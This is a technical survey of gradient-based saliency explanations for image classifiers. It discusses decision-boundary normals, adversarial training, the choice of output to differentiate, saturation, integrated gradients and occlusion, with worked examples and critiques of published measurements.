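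The gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear regions, but the condition can still hold because it only compares other points with $x$ itself. It requires a $\lambda$ large enough to cover the nearest jump. In the earlier network with three hidden units, at the input $(1, 0.8)$, a hidden unit switches on at a distance of 0.2 and changes the gradient from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 4)$, so $\lambda$ must be at least $4/0.2 = 20$. The boundary is at a distance of 0.92, which makes the bound about 18, while the actual difference is 4. For networks like this, the bound depends on the right quantities, the size of the jumps and how near they are, but it's too loose to predict the angle.

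### Measurements on image networks

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. They used 5,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 1,500 correctly classified images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary network with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change to each training input within a fixed limit, then updates the network's weights using the changed input.

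Finding the exact nearest boundary point is intractable, so they ran three algorithms that search for small changes to an image which alter its predicted label, and kept the result closest to the original. They then computed the gradient of the predicted class's logit at the original image and at this closest result, and measured the Euclidean distance between the two gradients.

| Network | Limit on changes in training | Average distance to the point found | Searches that changed the label | Mean difference between gradients |
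|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | none | 0.120 | 98.7% | 59.96 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | total length 0.5 | 1.096 | 99.9% | 1.23 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | none | 0.548 | 72.1% | 8.48 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | total length 3.0 | 2.617 | 74.1% | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 4/255 per colour value | 2.058 | 98.9% | 2.25 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 8/255 per colour value | 1.949 | 99.1% | 1.61 |

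The difference fell by a factor of 49 on CIFAR-10 and, with the limit on total length, by a factor of 21 on ImageNet, even though the boundary was several times further away in the adversarially trained networks. The greater distance by itself would have given the gradient more room to change. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training aligns the gradient more closely with the boundary's normal.

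When the search fails, it returns the last point it tried, which is still on the same side of the boundary as the image. This happened for more than a quarter of the images in two of the ImageNet networks, including the ordinary one. A successful search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, adding a second algorithm cut the average distance from 0.412 to 0.120, so the first algorithm alone would have picked points far from the nearest boundary.

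A bigger problem is that the comparison seems to use raw gradients. Wang and colleagues define the difference as a Euclidean distance and don't mention normalisation. The instructions for their code, *Implementation of Boundary Attributions for Normal (Vector) Explanations*, include a normalisation step only for displaying the maps. A raw difference shrinks when the gradients get shorter, even if the angle between them stays the same. For example, two gradients of length 60 at an angle of 60 degrees differ by 60. If training made both 49 times shorter without changing the angle, the difference would drop to about 1.2, almost exactly the change on CIFAR-10.

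Adversarial training probably shortened the gradients. On CIFAR-10, the boundary is about nine times further from the input afterwards. The margin between the two leading logits falls to zero over that distance, so its average slope towards the boundary must be smaller unless the margin also grew ninefold.

Separate evidence suggests that the gradient's direction improves too. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares networks by their normalised curvature, which is roughly the rate at which the gradient changes divided by the gradient's length. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't affect this measure. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training and a penalty on the gradient's length each reduced it more than a thousandfold. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the boundary was five to nine times further away after adversarial training with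 a limit on the perturbation's total length. If a thousandfold reduction in normalised curvature applied to those networks, the gradient's relative change on the way to the boundary would still fall by a factor of a hundred or more.

That calculation combines different networks, and curvature is an awkward measure for a ReLU network because the second derivatives are zero inside each region and the gradient changes in jumps between regions. Adversarial training likely turns the gradient towards the normal, but the factors of 49 and 21 probably overstate the improvement. Measuring the angle between the gradient at the input and the difference of the two logit gradients at the boundary would test this directly.

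### Explanations computed at the boundary

One can get the normal by finding the nearest boundary point and computing the gradient there instead of at the input. Wang and colleagues call the result a boundary-based saliency map. Its main limitation, they note, is that it describes only one piece of the boundary, while even a small network may have many pieces near an input.

Their second method takes in more of the surroundings by adapting integrated gradients, an existing method that compares an input with a baseline, often a black image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's average by the feature's difference from the baseline. Wang and colleagues use the nearest boundary point $x'$ as the baseline, so the attribution of feature $j$ is

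$$(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt.$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In a ReLU network, the integral is an average of the gradients of the regions the line crosses, weighted by how much of the line each region contains.

The three-unit network shows the effect. Its plain gradient at $(1, 0.8)$ is $(1, 0)$, which gives $x_2$ no weight. On the line from this input to the nearest boundary point, $(1.22, 1.69)$, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the first 22% of the way and $(1, 4)$ for the rest, which averages to about $(1, 3.11)$. Multiplying each component of this average by the input's coordinate minus the boundary point's gives attributions of $-0.22$ for $x_1$ and $-2.78$ for $x_2$. They add up to $-3$, the amount by which the input's score falls short of the boundary, and correctly assign most of that shortfall to $x_2$.

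Wang and colleagues tested the methods on photographs by measuring how well the attributions matched bounding boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The overlap score is the number of pixels that are in the box and have a positive attribution, divided by the number that meet at least one condition. The energy score is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.

| Method | Overlap, ordinary network | Energy, ordinary network | Overlap, adversarially trained | Energy, adversarially trained |
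|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the boundary | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients from the boundary | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

On the ordinary network, the gradient at the boundary did no better than the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a single piece of boundary isn't enough to find the relevant features. Another possible reason is that they differentiated only the predicted class's logit at the boundary. They therefore didn't test the true normal, which also depends on the rival class's logit.

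Integrating from the boundary gave the best overlap, at 0.38, but the overlap score is hard to interpret because a method can raise it by producing more positive attributions, wherever they are. If the boxes covered half of each image, a map with positive attributions at a random half of the pixels would have an overlap of $0.25/0.75 = 0.33$, the same as the plain gradient. With a random 61% of the pixels positive, the overlap would be 0.38. Integrating from the boundary probably produces more positive attributions, since its attributions must add up to the increase in the class's logit between the boundary and the input. Inside the boxes, 87% of its attribution by magnitude was positive, compared with 50% for the plain gradient.

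The energy score doesn't have this problem and is better evidence for the method. Integrating from the boundary raised the score from 0.47 to 0.54 on the ordinary network, about the same as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an input. Integrating from the boundary was clearly the best method on the adversarially trained network.

Wang and colleagues found that many bounding boxes missed relevant objects or included too much background. A more fundamental problem is that a network may use the background, in which case a faithful explanation should fall outside the box. Wang and colleagues advise users who want to locate an object to consider methods based on a network's internal activations, and to reserve gradient methods for checking whether a network has learned to rely on irrelevant features.

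One of their examples checks the explanation against the network's output instead of a bounding box. The network labeled a photograph of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". Integrated gradients with a black baseline suggested that the white dog supported the label, partly because black pixels match the baseline and so get no attribution. Integrating from the boundary put most of the weight on the black dog. Removing the black dog changed the label to "English foxhound", while removing the white dog left it unchanged. The boundary method therefore identified the right dog, though this is only one image.

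### Why saliency maps are noisy and unstable

A gradient that changes quickly on the way to the boundary can also change quickly in other directions. Two images that look identical may then have different saliency maps, even though the network gives them the same label with nearly the same score.

The small network from the start, with the score $3\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + 2\max(0, x_2 - 3)$, shows how this happens. At $(2, 1.99)$ the score is 0.03 and the gradient is $(3, -3)$. At $(2, 2.01)$ the score is 0 and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. The score changed by only 0.03, but the gradient dropped to zero because the input crossed from one linear region into another. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute noisy gradients to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. On this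 account, a speckled map may accurately show the network's sensitivity at that exact input, though it is a poor guide to the network's behaviour at inputs slightly further away.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, make the connection explicit for a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$ with a smooth function $H$. Its gradient is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$, and the mean-value theorem gives

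$$\lVert \nabla f(y) - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \Big(\sup_s |H''(s)|\Big) \lVert w \rVert^2 \, \lVert y - x \rVert.$$

The factor in front of $\lVert y - x \rVert$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the proposition about the normal. Large weights and a sharply bending $H$ both allow the map to change quickly. ReLU bends infinitely sharply at zero, so the formula is only a loose guide to the networks people normally train.

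Bhusal and colleagues then measured the instability on three image collections: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and the ten-class subset of ImageNet that Wang and colleagues used. They added random noise to each image, kept only the noisy versions that left the label unchanged, and compared the saliency maps using structural similarity, which measures how closely the patterns in two images match. They averaged the results across 1,000 test images per collection. The maps of ordinary networks deteriorated quickly as the noise increased and were the least stable in all three collections. Adversarially trained networks had more stable maps.

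Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate gradient-based explanations without changing the predicted label.

### The effects and costs of smoother networks

In experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training made networks much better at classifying images that an attacker had altered, but worse at classifying unaltered ones. Their method keeps adversarial training and adds a filter near the start of the network that blends each intermediate value with its neighbours.

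| Accuracy | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, unaltered images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, under attack | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet subset, unaltered images | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet subset, under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

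On the first two collections, adversarial training greatly improves robustness but lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. The tradeoff is much worse on the ImageNet subset, where accuracy fell by more than 25 points and the network still misclassified most of the altered images.

In return, the maps become sparser, concentrating on fewer pixels. Bhusal and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has an equal share of the attribution and close to 1 if one pixel has all of it. For the plain gradient, adversarial training raised the index from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on the ImageNet subset. The filter kept these gains and made the maps more stable under noise.

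Adversarial training also worsened one measure of stability. The measure is the largest ratio of relative change in the map to change in the logits among nearby inputs with the same label, so lower is better. With the plain gradient, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a cost of adversarial training, since the maps can change while the logits barely move. But the ratio also rises when the logits change less, and adversarial training is meant to make the output respond less to small changes in the input. Sparse maps may inflate the ratio further, because a tiny change to a near-zero attribution is large in relative terms. The result is therefore compatible with maps that change less than before, if the change in the logits shrank even more. The filter brought the ratio back down on all three datasets, but never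 to the level of the ordinary network.

People trusted classifications more when the gradient maps were smoother. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision the plain gradient maps for 20 images from each of the three kinds of network, without saying which was which. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much each map made them trust the classification. The ratings averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with the filter. The ordinary networks, which the students trusted least, were the most accurate on unaltered images. Some students described the maps from adversarially trained networks as sharp but incomplete.

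These ratings don't show that the smoother maps are more faithful. A separate test removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how much the model's output degraded, where a higher score means a more faithful map. For the plain gradient, adversarial training changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, while the score on the ImageNet subset stayed at 0.13. With the filter, the ImageNet score rose to 0.19, the only sizeable gain.

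Designing a network to have low curvature can also slow down the gradient's changes, without adversarial training. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) combined this design with a penalty on the gradient's length, which produced gradients about ten times as stable as those of ordinary networks. Compared with adversarially trained networks, these networks were more accurate, had lower curvature, and trained about 1.4 times as fast, with competitive robustness to attack. So stable gradients don't always require the ten-point loss of accuracy that Bhusal and colleagues found in their experiments.

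All of these methods produce a new network, so a clearer map may only reflect that the new network uses different features. Wang and colleagues mention this as another explanation for why adversarially trained networks have clearer maps, since these networks rely less on patterns that a tiny change to the input can disrupt. Retraining also doesn't help explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

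For an existing network, one can instead average its outputs over many noisy copies of the input. For a single ReLU unit with weights $w$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has the gradient

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top x}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right) w,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The gradient now rises gradually from zero to $w$ instead of jumping. It changes by at most about $0.4\,\lVert w \rVert / \sigma$ per unit of distance, so doubling the noise halves $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for one-layer networks and tested the idea on a ResNet-50 with 500 ImageNet images and 50 noisy copies of each. As they increased $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 0.35, the gradient at the input and the gradient at the boundary of the smoothed classifier became more similar. They again compared raw gradients,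 and averaging vectors that point in different directions also shortens them.

This kind of smoothing needs no retraining, but it gives the gradient of the smoothed classifier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this gradient can be less faithful to the original network. Mehrpanah and colleagues make a similar point about explanation methods that smooth their maps by replacing the network with a simpler surrogate. They call the resulting distortion the "explanation gap".

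## Which output should be differentiated, and what if the gradient is close to zero?

Computing an input gradient requires choosing a score to differentiate. The main candidates are a class's probability, the logarithm of that probability, the class's logit, and the difference between that logit and a rival class's. In a two-class model, the choice changes the gradient's length and sign but usually not the line it lies on. The exception is the gradient of a single logit, which can include a part that has no effect on the decision.

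### Five gradients of one model

Take a two-class logistic model with score $s = 3x_1 + x_2$ and probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ for the positive class. The score is the difference between the two classes' logits. At the input $(2, 1)$, the score is 7 and $p \approx 0.9991$. Because $dp/ds = p(1-p)$, each gradient in the table is, by the chain rule, a multiple of the weight vector $w = (3, 1)$.

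| Output | Gradient | At score 7 | On the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of logits, $s$ | $w$ | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Probability, $p$ | $p(1-p)\,w$ | (0.0027, 0.0009) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Log probability of the winning class, $\log p$ | $(1-p)\,w$ | (0.0027, 0.0009) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Log probability of the losing class, $\log(1-p)$ | $-p\,w$ | (−2.997, −0.999) | (−1.5, −0.5) |
| Sum of both log probabilities | $(1-2p)\,w$ | (−2.995, −0.998) | (0, 0) |

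The probability's gradient is about 275 times smaller at a score of 7 than on the decision boundary. Taking the logarithm helps for the losing class but not for the winning class, where $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$ and $p$ is almost 1. The losing class's probability is tiny, but it grows by a factor of 2.7 when the score falls from 7 to 6, and the gradient of its logarithm measures this relative change.

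The last row is the quantity that Ross and colleagues penalise in training. It has nearly its full length far from the boundary and vanishes on it, which is the opposite of how the probability's gradient behaves. They describe log-probability gradients as more consistent within decision regions than probability gradients. That is true of the sum and of the losing class, but the winning class's log probability flattens out just as the probability does.

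With $K$ classes, the sum becomes $\sum_k (1 - K p_k)\,\nabla z_k$, which is zero when all classes are equally probable, but not on every decision boundary. If the probability of class $i$ is close to 1, the sum is approximately $-\sum_{k \ne i} (\nabla z_i - \nabla z_k)$, which gives every other class equal weight, including those with negligible probability.

All five gradients in the table lie along the same line, so a saliency map that shows absolute values and rescales the largest to white looks the same for each of them, except on the boundary, where the gradient of the sum is zero. The differences matter when someone compares or averages gradients across inputs. An average of probability gradients, like the one Baehrens and colleagues used to rank molecular substructures, gives most weight to the inputs that the model is unsure about. In single-precision arithmetic, $p$ rounds to exactly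 1 once the score exceeds about 17, and a program that computes $p(1-p)$ then returns a gradient of zero.

### The part of a logit that decisions ignore

Srinivas and Fleuret's shift argument, described earlier, is the case against differentiating a single logit. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A shift can even remove the most important feature from the gradient. If the logistic model has the logits $z_1 = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = 0$, adding $-3x_1 + 4x_2$ to both changes the winning logit's gradient from $(3, 1)$ to $(0, 5)$, which gives no weight to $x_1$.

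How much of a logit's gradient is open to this kind of change? Rearranging the softmax formula gives

$$\nabla z_i = \nabla \log p_i + \nabla \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class wins. With the original logits, the gradient $(3, 1)$ at score 7 splits into $(0.003, 0.001)$ from the log probability and $(2.997, 0.999)$ from the shared term. So when a model is confident, nearly all of the winning logit's gradient comes from the shared term, unless that term is also flat.

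Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added it to every logit. They applied Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The heatmaps computed from logits moved to the top left corner of the picture, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

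Further training would not remove the extra term, because the loss does not depend on it. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone with access to a model repository could make this change, and that it would be hard to notice because the outputs stay the same. They also worry that training could produce such differences by accident, but their demonstration doesn't support this, since it used a deliberate change and only a few images.

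Probabilities and differences between logits escape the objection because $g$ cancels in both. With many classes, a difference requires a choice of rival:

- One can name a rival, as *Contrastive Concept Importance* does. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the margin between a target class and a chosen alternative to concepts extracted from the network, with signs that show which of the two classes a concept favours.
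- One can subtract the average logit. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, did this by subtracting from each weight in the last layer its mean over all classes, so that a neuron that contributes equally to every class gets no credit.
- One can subtract $\log \sum_{k \ne i} e^{z_k}$, a smooth version of the highest rival logit. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) offers this alongside the average and recommends it when one rival dominates.

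The smooth version has an advantage that follows from the softmax formula. Subtracting it from $z_i$ gives exactly $\log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, the log odds of class $i$, and the gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i(1-p_i)} = \sum_{k \ne i} \frac{p_k}{1-p_i}\,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_k).$$

The gradient of the log odds has the same direction as the probability's gradient, but its weights on the other classes add up to one, so it does not shrink merely because the model is confident. In the logistic example, it is $(3, 1)$ at every input. For a plain input gradient, the log odds therefore seem a better default than the logit or the probability.

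Lerma and Lucas also tried differentiating the log probability in an earlier comparison. With Grad-CAM, the maps looked almost the same as those for the probability, but they differed visibly with a variant that collects gradients along a path of images. The relation $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$ explains both results. Dividing by $p$ only rescales the map at a single image, but $p$ varies along a path, so the division changes how much each image counts.

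*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap for a probability, before the method cuts off negative values, is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps, with the same weights that the probability's gradient gives to differences between logit gradients. If the target's logit heatmap also highlights an object of another class, subtracting that class's heatmap removes that highlight.

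Not all measurements favour probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests explanations on networks with a planted trigger, so the correct answer is known. Methods of the Grad-CAM type did better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while the better choice varied for plain gradient methods. Logits also gave better localisation for both gradient and integration methods. Although the shift argument proves that logit gradients *can* be uninformative, they were evidently informative in these networks.

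Cancelling $g$ also doesn't guarantee a sensible gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very small, high-frequency sine wave to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient greatly. In the logistic model, adding $0.001 \sin(5000\,x_1)$ to the score changes it by at most 0.001, yet the derivative with respect to $x_1$ then varies between $-2$ and 8. This problem differs from the shift because the ripples are present in the model's outputs.

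### Why do logit gradients look meaningful at all?

Logit gradients often outline the object in a photograph, which is puzzling if nothing in training fixes them. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret treat a softmax classifier as a model of how probable each combination of image and class is, with the density $e^{z_i(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is a constant. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities. If the classes are equally common, the logit's gradient is the gradient of $\log p(x \mid i)$, the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class $i$. They hypothesize that logit gradients look meaningful because this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

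To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and deliberately made the implicit density better or worse. Score matching, the technique for improving it, adds a penalty to the training loss based on

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2 z_i\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla z_i \rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the sum of the logit's second derivatives. The expression is low where the logit has a peak, with negative curvature and little slope, so the penalty encourages the density to peak at real images. Computing the second derivatives would be slow, so they estimated the first term from how much the logit changes when random noise is added to the image.

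They compared the resulting network with an ordinary network, a network trained to *increase* the curvature term, and a network with a penalty only on the gradient's length. To check the implicit densities, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient to raise a class's logit, and used a separately trained classifier to label the final images.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
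|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Increased curvature term | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradients changed as the hypothesis predicts. Score matching and the length penalty gave maps that looked more like the objects, and increasing the curvature term gave the noisiest ones. Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value and measured the networks' remaining accuracy. The networks with score matching or the length penalty did best, and the one with the increased curvature term did worst.

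That test could favour networks that tolerate damaged images, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated it on the ordinary network alone, using each of the four networks' gradients to choose the pixels. Gradients from the score-matched and length-penalised networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. They count this in favour of score matching. But another network's gradients contain no information about the ordinary network's peculiarities, so the test may mostly measure how well a map separates object from background.

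The experiment supports a link between the implicit density and the look of the gradients, but it doesn't separate the effect of the density from that of smoothness. The score-matching penalty includes the gradient's length, and penalising the length alone produced more recognisable images with a smaller loss of accuracy. The ordinary network also assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, which fits badly with the idea that ordinary training produces a good density model. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce one. They advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients, or to use them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties.

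### Saturation

A model is saturated at an input if small changes to the features hardly affect its output. The logistic model's probability is saturated at score 7 because the function that turns scores into probabilities is nearly flat there, and differentiating the log odds instead solves the problem. But a network's scores can also be nearly flat before they reach the softmax, and then choosing a different output doesn't restore the gradient.

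Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found that gradients close to zero were common in GoogleNet, a 22-layer image network. They gradually brightened 30 random ImageNet images from black to full intensity. The probability of the predicted class levelled off in every case, even when its final value was well below 1. For most images, this happened at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features flatten only after the network has learned those features well.

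A feature can be important even when its gradient is zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero because a small change in $x$ would not affect the output. But setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, and the gradient at $x = 2$ doesn't measure that effect.

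Changing one feature by a large amount doesn't always reveal its importance either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a network whose output rises with $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. At $(1, 1)$ both derivatives are zero, and setting either feature to zero leaves the output unchanged because the other keeps the sum at 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output, which shows that they matter.

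Decision trees are an extreme case because their output is a step function, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, whatever the tree has learned. Wycoff (2024), in *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, recovers a useful slope by taking the difference between the average outputs on the two sides of a split and dividing it by half the width of the region being split.

Saliency maps can hide saturation because they are usually rescaled for display. In one of the GoogleNet examples, the network labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the bright pixels in the gradient map were to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They conclude that the gradient had failed to measure importance. More exactly, a small change to any pixel of that image would have had little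 effect, and rescaling made the small slopes look significant. Printing the length of the gradient beside the map would have shown readers how small the slopes were.

### Second derivatives and gradient times input

Baehrens and colleagues considered a case where the gradient is exactly zero. Three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. At its centre, the probability of the middle class is at its maximum, so the gradient vanishes, although moving left or right would eventually change the label. The first term of the Taylor expansion that doesn't vanish is the quadratic one,

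$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small change to the input and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, here of the probability of *not* belonging to the predicted class. For changes of a fixed length, this term is largest along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, that eigenvector is horizontal, which correctly identifies the feature that matters.

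The eigenvector has no sign, since $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ give the same quadratic term. This suits the three clusters, where moving either way leads to another class, but it means the method can't show whether to raise or lower a feature. The method also doesn't help where the function is flat, because the second derivatives vanish along with the first. In the logistic model, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.009 at score 7, and both it and the gradient are a thousand times smaller by score 14. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the Hessian of a logit is zero everywhere. When the explanation comes from a smooth approximation of the classifier, Baehrens and colleagues suggest smoothing more heavily, which can restore a nonzero gradient at points not too far from the boundary.

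Shrikumar and colleagues explain that multiplying a derivative by the feature's value gives a first-order estimate, $x_j\, \partial f / \partial x_j$, of how much the output would drop if the feature were set to zero. For the logistic score at $(2, 1)$, the products are 6 and 1, which add up to the score of 7. A word that is absent from a document gets a product of zero, however large its derivative.

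Multiplying each derivative by its feature's value doesn't fix saturation, because a derivative near zero still gives a product near zero. When the probability is differentiated, the two products add up to 0.006, even though setting both features to zero would lower the probability from 0.999 to 0.5. The products also depend on where a feature's scale has its zero. If 20 °C is recorded as 293 kelvin and the model is adjusted to match, the derivative stays the same but the product becomes nearly fifteen times as large.

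Shrikumar and colleagues tested the method on a network that had to detect whether a stretch of DNA contained both of two short patterns, "GATA" and "CAGATG". In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed "GATA". Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, so a neuron that is off can still receive credit if the reference input turns it on. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

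### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also uses a reference input, the baseline, but needs only ordinary gradients. The formula given earlier for the nearest boundary point works with any baseline $x'$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The integral covers the whole line from the baseline to the input, so it includes the part where the function is still rising. In the one-feature example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. For the function that stops rising at $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, each feature gets half the total attribution at $(1, 1)$.

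The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. To see why, let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

and integrating both sides gives the total change on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. For the logistic probability with the baseline $(0, 0)$, the attributions are 0.428 and 0.071. They add up to 0.499, the rise from 0.5 to 0.999, which the gradient at the input all but missed.

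In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average of the gradients at equally spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check, because a sum that is clearly off means there are too few points.

The method has also exposed a flaw in the architecture of a chemistry network. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This happened because the network had not fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

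Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. In the logistic model, the following baselines all have a score of 0, so the attributions for the score at $(2, 1)$ add up to 7 for each baseline.

| Baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| (1, −3) | 3 | 4 |
| (−0.1, 0.3), the nearest boundary point | 6.3 | 0.7 |

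Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings set to zero. They warn against a baseline that meets only the first condition. For example, an image of something else with a tiny adversarial change can score near zero for the target class, but the attributions would then partly describe that image. Even a black image isn't neutral if the network uses darkness as evidence, as with the black dog in the earlier photograph.

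The straight line is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but averaging over several paths can do so too. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so it gets all the credit. Changing the features from their baseline to their input values one at a time, in both orders, and averaging the results gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey add that the theorems singling out integrated gradients all assume a particular kind of attribution and a particular path from the start.

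Integrating doesn't remove the shift problem either. Adding $g$ to every logit changes the attributions for a single logit by the integrated gradients of $g$. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities for path methods, which can cope with saturation, and logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that use one gradient, which may be close to zero. The benchmark with planted triggers favored the opposite choice for both kinds of method. A difference of logits, or the log odds, avoids both the shift and the flattening caused by the softmax, but neither the recommendation nor the reported comparison covers it.

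## How are perturbation explanations related to the gradient?

Unlike integrated gradients, which needs derivatives at many inputs, a perturbation method needs only the model's outputs. It changes or removes features and infers their importance from how the output changes. Ross and colleagues compared input gradients with one such method, LIME, and call them "similar in spirit" to it. With Gaussian noise, the expected explanation from a simplified version of LIME exactly equals the average gradient over the same noise. The standard version can differ from the gradient, even in sign.

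### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion, which replaces one feature with a neutral value $r_j$ and records how much the score drops:

$$\Delta_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ replaced by } r_j).$$

When $r_j = 0$, gradient times input is the first-order estimate of this drop, and it is exact for a linear model. In other models, occlusion measures the actual effect of a large change, which the derivative can only estimate by extrapolation.

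Removing a single pixel hardly changes an image classifier's output, so occlusion methods usually slide a square patch across the image, covering one region at a time. Filling the patch with grey makes an image unlike any photograph. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead fills it with content that a second network generates from the rest of the image.

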